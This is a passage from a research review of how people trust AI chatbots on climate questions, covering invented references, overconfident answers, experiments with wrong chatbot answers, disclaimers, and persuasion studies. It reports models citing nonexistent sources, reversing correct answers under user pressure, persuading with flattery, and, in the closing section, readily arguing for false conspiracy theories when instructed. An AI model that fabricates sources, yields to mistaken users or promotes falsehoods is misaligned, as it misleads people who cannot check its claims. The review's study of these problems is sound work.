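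An LLM can learn the substance of a subject from thousands of documents without retaining the details of any one of them. It can therefore write a competent answer without having consulted the references it cites. Most readers judge an unfamiliar answer partly by whether it seems competent, and the answers in CLINB often were, so readers may naturally assume that the references were consulted. That would be a reasonable inference about a human author, who normally has to read about a subject to know it well.

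Readers need no climate training to notice that a link leads to a missing page, but few will open every link. If an answer has six references and each has a 10% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 47%. At 25%, it is 82%. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be. At these rates, a reader who opens just one link has a 75% to 90% chance of finding that it works, and may then trust the other five.

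A working link doesn't show that the source supports the claim, either. Up to half of the sources in CLINB were inaccessible to the automated checks, for example because of paywalls. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best citations, also had the highest share of paywalled ones, probably because it cited more peer-reviewed research. A non-expert who reaches a paywalled page may see a suitable title and summary, but not the passage that would confirm the claim. Even if the whole paper is available, they still have to understand it. In their research review, *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded that spotting errors in AI answers often requires expertise in the subject.

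Expertise was not always enough to catch errors in CLINB. One question asked how a particular set of climate simulations works, and the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the atmospheric model, according to Gemini's explanation of the rubric it drafted. Many of the voters had relevant academic training, but the answers were technical and checking every detail would have taken a long time.

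Huebscher and colleagues removed the Gemini judge's instructions to penalise invalid links and left its other instructions unchanged. OpenAI o3 rose from third place to first, even though about a quarter of its links were invalid. Its lead grew when the judge was asked only to choose the better answer. People may have different tastes from an AI judge, so this doesn't measure how readers would respond, but it does show that o3's answers looked very good to a judge that accepted the references without checking them.

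### Overstated certainty about climate impacts

The reversals under pressure and Grok's answers to the sceptical user mostly played climate change down, but models can also err towards alarm. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang summarised work in which GPT models rated their confidence in statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The IPCC had already assigned each statement a confidence level, and the models generally gave higher ratings. Users often assign a chatbot an expert role in the hope of a more careful answer, but the gap widened when Tamang told the models to answer as a climate scientist.

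*CLIMATE IN THE MACHINE* (2025), Tamang's doctoral thesis, compares the models that overestimated certainty with one that did not. For example, if the IPCC has medium confidence that warming will reduce a certain crop's yield, a model that reports high confidence makes the harm seem more certain, but it doesn't necessarily predict a larger loss.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a similar tendency across a wider range of climate statements. They removed the confidence labels from 300 IPCC sentences and asked models to choose between low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 48.7% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Most models were too confident on average, particularly about statements the IPCC had labelled low or medium. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a model that misjudges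 a low-confidence statement can only rate it too high. Longer reasoning made the overconfidence worse. Web search raised accuracy to 89.3%, though the model may have found the original sentence with its label.

This overconfidence may not be a bias towards alarm. Some IPCC statements are about solutions, and overconfidence in those would make the outlook seem better than it is. *Generics in science communication* found that LLMs rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, across several fields. The models in Tamang's research may therefore have overrated the statements because they were scientific, not because they described harm. Asking the same models about harmful and beneficial effects to which the IPCC assigns equal confidence would help separate the two explanations.

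The text that models learn from may also contribute. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, an analysis of about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, found that the IPCC's public summaries lean towards the severe end of its technical evidence, and that newspapers lean further the same way. Both stay within the scientifically accepted ranges. The shift comes mainly from emphasising the larger figures and less from leaving out uncertainty, so it would better explain why models exaggerate numbers than why they sound too confident.

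Readers are unlikely to correct for either. In an earlier test that Lacombe and colleagues used for comparison, three college-educated people without climate expertise picked the correct IPCC confidence label 36.2% of the time. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who does only a little better than chance will seldom notice that a chatbot has reported medium confidence as high.

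## Experiments in which the chatbot is wrong

To test whether readers accept wrong answers, researchers have to show them answers that the researchers know are wrong. The experiments so far have used questions about general knowledge, science, medicine and economics. None used a wrong answer about the climate, so their results apply to climate answers only by analogy.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the experiment closest to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with four options each. One asked which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil (Colombia), and another asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins). Each question came with an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with working links. For each participant, three randomly chosen answers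 were right and the other three were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and the others had a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and friendly language.

Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on their accounts of whether they had checked.

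### Who checked, and how often they were right

On any one question, 62% to 64% of participants checked by opening at least one other page, and only 28% opened none during the whole experiment. Checking seems to have been a personal habit, since 82 participants opened an ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so the wrong answers evidently didn't look suspicious.

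Yazan and colleagues' statistical model estimates imply that an average participant using the neutral chatbot answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly when the chatbot was right, but only 15% to 23% when it was wrong. Guessing at random would get 25% right.

The chatbot did not cause all of these mistakes. By the same kind of estimate, an average participant chose the neutral chatbot's wrong option about 35% of the time, so at least a third of the answers were one of the other two wrong options. The researchers took those options from misleading search results and deliberately picked questions on which sources conflict. Someone who distrusted the chatbot and searched the web could easily find a different error. One of the official answers is debatable because it depends on what counts as recognising internet access as a basic human right. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment can't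 show how well people would have done with a search engine alone.

This makes it a harsh test of checking. Reliable sources agree on the basic facts of climate change and are easy to find, so people who search the web should catch an error about the cause of warming much more often. Searching would probably help less with a question about the combined effect of two climate policies, because few web pages contain the answer.

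### The effect of trust on the final answer

Participants also rated their trust in chatbots as a source of information. The average was 3.4 on a 7-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, so this was not an especially trusting group. The researchers then estimated how trust was related to the chance of a correct final answer, using a method called logistic regression. It works with odds:

**odds of a correct answer = chance of being right / chance of being wrong**

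A 25% chance of being right gives odds of 0.33, and a 50% chance gives odds of 1. The method produces a coefficient for each factor. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of that coefficient gives the number by which the odds are multiplied when the factor rises by one unit. When the chatbot was wrong, the coefficient for trust was −0.37, so a rise in trust of one standard deviation, or about 1.15 points on the trust scale, went with odds of being right that were about 0.69 times as high (e^−0.37).

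If a participant has a 25% chance of answering correctly despite the chatbot's error, a similar participant with one more unit of trust has a chance of about 19% (the odds fall from 0.33 to 0.23). With two more units, the chance is about 14%.

When the chatbot was right, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.72 with each additional unit of trust (a coefficient of 0.54). For example, a participant's chance of answering correctly would rise from 75% to 84% with one more unit. The table shows the same calculation for other factors, where "no clear effect" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

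| One unit more of | Odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | Odds when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | × 0.69 | × 1.72 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | × 0.64 | × 1.42 |
| Thinking the question was hard for a chatbot | × 2.48 | × 0.21 |
| Knowing terms such as "hallucination" | × 1.51 | no clear effect |
| Visits to other AI sources | no clear effect | × 1.70 |
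| Visits to other websites | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Trust made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. The chatbot was wrong on half the questions, and over all of them the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, as the best models are on climate facts, the same estimates imply that a more trusting person would be about 7 percentage points more accurate overall but would still miss more of the chatbot's errors.

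Feeling familiar with the topic had the same effect. People who thought they knew a subject did worse when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because its answer resembled something they half remembered. Knowledge of AI terms was the only factor in the table that helped people when the chatbot was wrong without clearly hurting them when it was right. It did not make people check more often, so it may have helped them judge what they found when they did check.

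The 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 figure runs from about 0.50 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. The researchers measured trust after the questions, so participants who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings. Some of the relationship could therefore come from accuracy affecting trust. However, the calculation holds constant how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot. Trust probably affects that judgement too, in which case 0.69 understates the full effect of trust.

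### How people check an answer

Visiting other websites did not measurably improve accuracy in this experiment. Visiting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI tool to verify the first. But the association was clear only when the first chatbot was already right, so their results give little support for using a second tool to catch errors. They had chosen questions that LLMs tend to get wrong, so a second one may well have repeated the error. Participants were also no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other AI sources more than they usually did, which suggests that the higher accuracy came from differences between participants rather than from consulting those sources.

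Page counts don't show what people look for when they check. In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), at the Technion in Israel, watched 30 adults research science questions with both Google and Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources, and then interviewed them. Each participant advised an imaginary friend on whether to buy a juice-based detox kit, then chose a second question from a list of ten. Most picked subjects such as disposable utensils or Ritalin for children. One picked wind turbines, the topic closest to climate change in the study.

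People judged the content in much the same way with both tools. With Google, 25 of the 30 considered whether the information was plausible or fitted what they already knew, and 27 did so with Bing-Chat. But they used sources differently. With Google, all 30 consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official sites or academic articles, even when these were not the first results. With Bing-Chat, half clicked on the sources it cited, mainly to check whether its summary matched them.

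Comparing a chatbot's answer with its cited source would catch some of the unsupported claims and dead links that LLMs produce, but it can miss errors in the source itself. If a chatbot faithfully summarises a blog that denies human-caused warming, a reader who compares the two will find no problem. Checking other sources would reveal the error, but participants mostly let Bing-Chat choose the sources. Only 12 described judging the chatbot by the kind of sources it cited, largely by recognising the names.

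No participant used Google or Bing-Chat to look for the scientific consensus on their question. For many climate questions, this would be one of the most useful things a non-expert could do, since it doesn't require them to assess the evidence themselves. The participants also didn't ask the chatbot why it had chosen its sources, although the researchers had introduced this kind of questioning beforehand.

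The study contained no planted errors, so it describes how people check but not how well. It is also small, and the participants used a 2023 chatbot that was new to most of them. They knew that researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual. Evidence from outside experiments also suggests that people usually check less. *Why we believe chatbots*, a research review by Jaidka and Cai (2026), cites tracking data from 900 US adults, who clicked on a source inside an AI-written search summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were no doubt trivial, but 1% is still far below the 50% who clicked at the Technion.

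Some people check a chatbot's answer by asking it again. In a think-aloud study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants described their reasoning as they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant's final answer matched it. Participants said they felt more confident partly because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer, though a model can repeat an error. Inconsistent answers were more helpful, and one participant who noticed them checked individual details over three more rounds of questions and arrived at the correct answer.

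### Proposed causes of overtrust

Jaidka and Cai argue that people trust chatbots largely because of how the answers look and sound. One proposed cause is fluency, since people tend to judge information as more likely to be true when it is easy to read. In older experiments, people judged statements more truthful in a clear font than in one that was harder to read, and rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than versions that did not rhyme. An LLM writes smoothly whether or not it has the facts right, so the same effect should make its errors more believable.

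Those experiments tested ease of reading and did not involve chatbots. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) describe the closest evidence for AI text, a study of tweets, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. People recognised true tweets more quickly and accurately when AI had written them, but they were worse at spotting false tweets written by AI. Ease of reading could explain this, but AI-written and human-written tweets also differ in other ways. A direct test would give people the same wrong climate answer in smooth and in clumsy prose.

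A second proposed cause is politeness. People apply social habits to computers that behave like people, and may take a courteous reply as a sign of competence. Yazan and colleagues' experiment with the warm chatbot tests this fairly directly, although the chatbot's emojis and enthusiasm go beyond ordinary politeness. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, raising the probability for an average participant from about 35% to 53%. Only seven of the 199 participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust.

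The researchers emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only on wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was almost the same size and narrowly missed significance, so warmth probably increased agreement with both. It did not clearly reduce accuracy, perhaps because some of the people it swayed would otherwise have picked another wrong option. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion in conversations about science and logic questions. The study did not assign flattery at random, so this is weaker evidence than the test of warmth.

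The third proposed cause is that a chatbot gives one finished answer, while a search engine gives a list of sources. Someone reading a list can see that two websites disagree, but a chatbot may settle the disagreement without mentioning it. In an experiment described by Jaidka and Cai, people in the United States and India explored political information through either a chatbot or a fixed list of results. The chatbot users reported more confidence and felt they had learned more, but those whose chatbot used a search system based on GPT-4o became worse at identifying misinformation. That system also retrieved less relevant material, so the chatbot format was probably not the only reason they got worse.

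People may also trust chatbots because they think machines are more objective than humans. At the Technion, a dozen participants trusted Bing-Chat partly for this reason, and one asked, "What do I know compared to it?" But when Spearing and colleagues gave readers the same misleading article, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human author, it influenced both groups to a similar degree. The belief in machine objectivity may matter more when people use a chatbot than when they read an article attributed to one.

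### Errors that readers notice

People do reject some wrong answers. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about health problems, such as chest pain, a rash or a child with a high fever. Ten gave accurate advice and five did not. Without searching the web, participants trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a 7-point scale. They were also less willing to follow it, with an average rating of about 3.1, compared with 5.1 for the accurate advice.

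Participants found some errors much easier to spot than others. Only 11% thought it was accurate to tell someone to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, but 36% accepted that a headache with disturbed vision was probably just eye strain or dehydration. The second claim is less extreme and sounds like something a sensible friend might say. The chatbot's tone made little difference, since participants generally thought it sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

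Participants were probably more alert to errors than they would be at home, because the study asked them directly whether each piece of advice was accurate. The conversations were hypothetical, and everyone saw them in the same order, so people may have become better at spotting errors as they went along. The researchers judged the accuracy of the advice themselves, without asking a clinician to confirm it. These limitations probably don't explain the two-point gap, but they make it hard to estimate how often people would accept inaccurate advice in real life.

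Jones and colleagues found no such advantage for true answers. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the last question, the LLM always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 82% of students when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

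The two results are compatible if people rely on what they already know. Most adults have some idea of when a fever is dangerous. The students got only 49% of the original questions right, no better than guessing between two options, and they felt especially unsure about the last question. The LLM had also been told to persuade them, which is unusual for an ordinary chatbot.

Climate answers include both kinds of error. Many non-experts would probably notice if a chatbot called global warming a hoax, as they noticed the advice to ignore heartburn, but few would notice if it doubled a figure for sea-level rise. These subtler errors are also more likely to reach people who have no reason to doubt them.

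### Warnings and corrections

If readers can't find the error themselves, someone could warn them that AI makes mistakes or tell them afterwards what was wrong. Spearing and colleagues compared these approaches in two experiments with US adults. In the first, most of the 603 participants read a 529-word article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It made a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read about a retiring radio host.

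Some participants first read a 174-word warning that AI systems learn from biased human writing, cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate, and sometimes make plainly false claims. Researchers call this kind of advance warning inoculation. Others saw ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Another group first read a passage praising AI's strengths. Everyone then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims about trickle-down economics, which the researchers used to measure how much people relied on the article.

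The advance warning, which explained why AI text can be unreliable, lowered people's stated trust in AI-generated information, while the disclaimer had no clear effect on it. Neither reduced the article's influence. People who had read the warning still leaned towards the article's conclusions about as much as people who had received no warning.

The second experiment, with 620 people, used a more deceptive article that included invented experts and statistics. The warning was longer and now specifically mentioned fake evidence. The researchers also tested debunking, which means correcting misinformation after people have seen it. The 77-word correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The table compares each approach with reading the misleading AI article alone.

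| Experiment | Added to the article | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Praise of AI beforehand | no clear change | no clear change |
| First | Disclaimer afterwards | no clear change | no clear change |
| First | Warning beforehand | lower | no clear change |
| Second | Longer warning beforehand | lower | no clear change |
| Second | Correction afterwards | no clear change | lower |
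| Second | Both warning and correction | lower | lowest |

The warning changed readers' general trust without clearly changing their reliance on the particular text, and the correction did the opposite, so the two can evidently change separately. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who had seen the warning were suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. A non-expert reading about the climate would be in the same position, aware that a chatbot might be wrong but not knowing which sentences to doubt.

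In the second experiment, the warning reduced the article's influence, but the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance. The warning's effect did not differ reliably from the correction's, so the results don't prove that corrections work better than warnings. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Participants who received both had views statistically indistinguishable from those of the control group, though a small effect of the article may have remained.

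A correction also requires somebody to know about the error and reach the person who read it. That is possible for a published article, but a chatbot's answer to one person's question about flood risk is normally private, so fact-checkers won't see it. A short disclaimer can appear before every answer, which is presumably why companies prefer it.

Other evidence suggests that such disclaimers do little. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and trust was generally high regardless of the disclaimer. In Denecke and Gabarron's medical conversations, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from 41% to nearly 90% without one. The seriousness of the symptoms and the quality of the advice also varied, so these figures don't isolate the disclaimer's effect, but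 they show no consistent benefit.

### Better calibration or less trust in everything

Even a warning that reduced reliance might not help people, because those who trust all answers less also reject correct ones. A warning improves calibration only if it makes people better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Spearing and colleagues could not test this, because none of their participants read an accurate AI article on the subject. They cite earlier experiments in which people thought headlines were less accurate if they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false. Their warning may cause the same general loss of trust, since it describes the faults of AI without giving readers a way to recognise a particular error.

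Attempts to improve calibration directly have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a test of three interventions. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after making a poor decision. The review also covers the controlled experiment that followed the think-aloud study of ChatGPT users. In that experiment, explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Cited sources and inconsistencies within a wrong explanation were both associated with less overreliance, probably because they gave readers something specific to check.

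The clearest improvement came from telling people whether the chatbot had been right. In some of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant with a record of being right then persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, participants had no way of telling which assistant had misled them, even after several conversations. The assistant with the better record persuaded them 38% of the time and the other 48%, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the two.

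Feedback did not fully remove overtrust. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question. About 40% might have switched by chance because they were so unsure. The instructions had also told all students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, a warning roughly equivalent to a disclaimer.

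Someone who asks a chatbot how much a coal tax would reduce warming by 2100 will not soon find out if the answer was wrong, as they would with a train time.

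## Experiments in which people discuss climate with a chatbot

In experiments about climate, researchers have usually given people a chatbot that mostly gets the science right and measured whether their beliefs improved. The results show how much a non-expert can gain from trusting a chatbot. Some experiments found real gains, and others found almost none. When researchers contacted people again later, most or all of the gain had disappeared within a month.

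### Early conversations with GPT-3

The first large experiment ran from December 2021 to February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and was published in 2024. Researchers recruited 4,240 people through a crowdsourcing website and randomly assigned each to discuss either climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement with GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI. Participants chose what to ask over six to twelve exchanges and rated their views on a 5-point scale before and after. The researchers analysed the results for 3,290 participants, after excluding those who failed attention checks or never discussed the subject.

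The quarter of participants who most doubted climate change moved 0.2 points further towards the scientific view than everyone else. But they liked the chatbot less and were less willing to continue the conversation or recommend it. GPT-3 was more likely to offer these doubters links to outside sources, although it had no access to the web and wrote the links from memory.

Persuasion may not explain all of the 0.2 points. The analysis compared doubters with other participants rather than with doubters who had no such conversation. People selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. For example, if 15% of the variation in answers were chance, two groups 1.3 points apart would appear to move 0.2 points closer without anyone changing their mind. The 15% and 1.3 points are invented, but not unusual. The researchers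 also did not check whether the change lasted.

### Arguments against a person's own doubts

Later experiments had better comparison groups and used chatbots that could answer a specific objection. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 of them had one. The most common reservation was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%) and worrying about the economic effects of climate policies (8%).

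One group then talked with an LLM that the researchers had prompted to address each person's reservation. A control group talked with the LLM about something irrelevant. The remaining participants also talked with it about something irrelevant, then read a statement about the scientific consensus.

Talking with the LLM made people less convinced of their reservation, while the consensus statement had no clear effect on it. Both shifted general attitudes in favour of climate action, but the LLM had a larger effect, especially on willingness to make sacrifices. Its effect was about the same whatever people had believed beforehand, although Republicans moved less than Democrats or independents. After a month, roughly 35% to 40% of the effect remained.

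People whose reservations weaken don't always end up with more accurate beliefs. Someone who stops thinking that warming is natural has corrected an error, but feeling overwhelmed is not a factual mistake, and concern about the cost of a policy may be reasonable. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an LLM can change climate attitudes than that it makes them more accurate.

Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland had less success with climate sceptics. Conversations with ChatGPT changed some views, but the effects were small, inconsistent and prone to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) noted in *Addressing climate action misperceptions with generative AI* that the effects had disappeared after two weeks.

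The two teams used different comparisons, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Hornsey's comparison group read a press release about a climate science report, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to ordinary climate information. Czarnek's control group got no climate information. Hornsey's team also measured general scepticism, which is probably harder to shift than a single reservation that the whole conversation addresses.

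The difference in how long the effects lasted may be smaller than it looks. If the effect in Czarnek and colleagues' experiment shrank by the same proportion each day until 36% of it was left after a month, about 62% would have been left after two weeks. An effect that started small could become too small to detect after shrinking that much.

Tests of simple consensus messages, without any AI, give some idea of what counts as a large effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports results from 10,527 people. The message reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), but it raised belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly increase support for public action. A chatbot that does better than a consensus message may therefore still have little effect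 on people's wider views on climate.

### Learning which actions cut emissions

Remshard and colleagues studied 1,201 people in the US who had no doubts about climate change. All were "Alarmed", the most concerned category in a standard survey of climate attitudes. Such people often overestimate the benefit of small actions and underestimate that of large ones. To test whether a chatbot could correct this, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups.

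One group talked to a personalised climate chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot had a list of climate actions classified by their effect on emissions, and the participant's answers to questions about their home, car and views, so it could avoid recommending a heat pump to someone who rents. Another group talked to an ordinary chatbot that ran on the same LLM without this information. A third group searched Google, with the AI-written summaries removed, and had to open at least five links. The last group neither talked to a chatbot nor searched.

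Participants in the chatbot groups asked their own questions, and the researchers did not tell them that a test would follow. This setup is closer to normal use than an experiment that uses a chatbot to try to change a stated belief. Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by how much each action reduces a person's emissions, and said how likely they were to take each one.

| Result | Personalised climate chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | Web search | No conversation |
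|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ranking error, in places (lower is better) | 4.01 | 4.23 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Intention to take high-impact actions (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.43 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Willingness to take collective action (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.94 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | 85.8 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.3 |

The ranking error is the average number of places by which someone put an action too high or too low. For comparison, putting the actions in a random order would give an error of:

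**(14² − 1) / (3 × 14) = 4.64 places**

The rankings of people who had no conversation were only about 8% of the way from random to perfect. The rankings of those who used the personalised chatbot were about 14% of the way, which is still poor given that the chatbot's instructions contained the classifications and people took the test soon after using it.

The personalised chatbot produced significantly better rankings than the ordinary chatbot or no conversation, but its advantage over web search could have been due to chance. When participants only had to sort the actions by whether their effects were small, moderate or large, the groups did not differ reliably.

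The ordinary chatbot's result matters most here because that is the kind of chatbot people normally get. Its users ranked the actions almost exactly as badly as people who had learned nothing, differing by only 0.03 places. Yet users of the two chatbots rated the conversation 84 out of 100 on average, and its helpfulness 86. If they judged how much they had learned by how helpful the conversation felt, they would have greatly overestimated it.

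Remshard and colleagues concluded that web search improved knowledge and that both chatbots increased intentions to act, but their figures only weakly support either conclusion. Web searchers ranked the actions 0.08 places better than people who did nothing, less than the difference's standard error (about 0.09). The ordinary chatbot raised intentions by only 0.03 on a 5-point scale. The clearest difference in intentions, between the personalised chatbot and web search, was a modest 0.22 standard deviations. The personalised chatbot's lead over no conversation narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons.

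Better rankings did not explain the higher intentions among users of the personalised chatbot. Something other than knowing which actions work seems to have made people more willing to act, perhaps the chatbot's encouragement or its suggestions of things they could do. This would be a problem if the advice were wrong, since encouragement could make people just as willing to take an ineffective action. The experiment had no follow-up, and people often fail to do what they say they intend to.

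### Who finds a chatbot believable

A chatbot can only correct people who take its answers seriously. In Wang's experiment, published in September 2026, people who already accepted the scientific consensus found ChatGPT's climate answers more credible. The answers themselves mattered less, but after Wang controlled for differences between readers, people still found answers with a more positive tone and richer content more credible. These are correlations, so they don't show that rewriting an answer would make a doubter believe it.

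This suggests that accurate answers are most credible to people who already accept climate science. But low credibility ratings don't necessarily stop people from changing their minds. In the GPT-3 experiment, doubters liked the chatbot least but changed their views the most, and Czarnek and colleagues found that people's earlier beliefs made no clear difference to the chatbot's effect. A doubter may rate a chatbot as biased and still find one of its arguments hard to refute.

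Sceptical users can also trust a chatbot because it presents their side. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot called Infobot that offered eight headlines about climate change. Four came from mainstream articles in favour of climate action and four from articles opposing it, two of which described a secret plot by powerful people. Participants chose at least four headlines and read a summary of each article. Infobot did not write its own answers, so the study is about trust in a chatbot as a messenger rather than in text from an LLM.

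In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs of any kind trusted Infobot more than people with weak ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The 84 strong believers gave it an average trust rating of 5.48 out of 7, compared with 4.39 among the 93 weak believers. The strong believers were also keener to use it again (5.86 against 4.05). Both groups chose a similar mix of articles, slightly more than half of them mainstream. But the strong believers spent less time than the others on three of the four mainstream articles and one of the four opposing ones. They spent an average of about 13 seconds on one mainstream summary, compared with about 30 seconds for the others.

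The two groups did not differ in how far they accepted that humans are warming the planet, so many of the conspiracy believers may have found nothing to object to in the mainstream articles. Dolan (2026) reported in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that a second study, which selected people for conspiracy beliefs about climate change specifically, found the same pattern of higher trust. That study had only 58 participants, 23 of them with strong beliefs.

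The high ratings may have other causes. The conspiracy believers in the first study were much younger, and Wang found that younger people gave ChatGPT more credit. The instructions also told participants that news chatbots present a balanced selection, so some may have repeated this in their ratings.

Dubey and colleagues present Infobot as a way to get people to read views they would otherwise avoid. However, they measured trust rather than belief, and half of what Infobot offered argued against climate action. Dubey told Dolan that this kind of balance could end up "legitimising misinformation", because scientists do not seriously dispute that climate change is happening. Giving equal space to both sides of a settled question may be an effective way for a chatbot to earn undeserved trust.

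AI can also engage sceptics without presenting the science as evenly divided. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) used it to reword the headlines of climate science articles so that sceptics would engage with them more. Those who engaged had moved closer to the scientific consensus by the end of the study. They got their information from the articles, so there was much less chance of an LLM introducing errors.

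### The case that chatbots improve climate beliefs

Someone could accept all the evidence about invented references and unchecked answers, and still argue that non-experts would do well to trust chatbots more. Most of them know little about climate science, and the best models in the UNESCO and UCL tests answered 88% to 96% of factual questions correctly. If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, whether they gain depends on whether the chatbot knows more than they do:

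**change in share of correct beliefs = share of answers accepted × (chatbot's accuracy − person's own accuracy)**

For example, suppose someone who would get 60% of a set of factual questions right asks a chatbot that gets 90% right, and adopts half of its answers. Their share of correct beliefs rises to 75%. If they adopted every answer, it would rise to 90%. They would believe all of the chatbot's errors, which is a clear case of overreliance, but they would also be much better informed than if they had ignored it.

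A person who gives up on chatbots may turn to a friend or social media, and neither is likely to be right 90% of the time. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can also respond to the exact point that bothers someone and keep answering questions for as long as they have them.

The best-known evidence that chatbots can change people's beliefs concerns conspiracy theories in general rather than climate change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months, far longer than any effect found in the climate experiments. According to the Science Media Centre, a fact-check of a sample of the AI's arguments found 99% of them true.

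The argument is sound for settled facts, but by the same formula it fails when the models do no better than chance, as they did in the UNESCO and UCL tests on the combined effect of two policies. Accepting their answers on this would not help a person who was guessing, and it would make someone who understood how the policies interact less accurate.

A chatbot can also be less accurate for the people with the most to learn, if it abandons correct answers when mistaken users object. The experiments with the best results largely avoided this because the researchers had told the LLM to argue against the user's view. The chatbots people normally use have no such instruction. The ordinary chatbot in Remshard and colleagues' experiment had none either, and its users' knowledge barely improved.

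### The same persuasion in favour of false claims

The hopeful argument assumes that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. If true claims were more persuasive, the outlook would be even better, because readers would reject some of the errors. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether true claims have this advantage in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with an LLM that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. The theories, about 91% of which were false, covered subjects such as the September 11 attacks and Area 51, so the results apply to climate change only by analogy.

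| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Conversations with the first two versions of GPT-4o raised belief in false theories about as much as they lowered it, and the small differences could be due to chance. The standard safeguards made no clear difference, because the ordinary model almost always followed the instruction to mislead.

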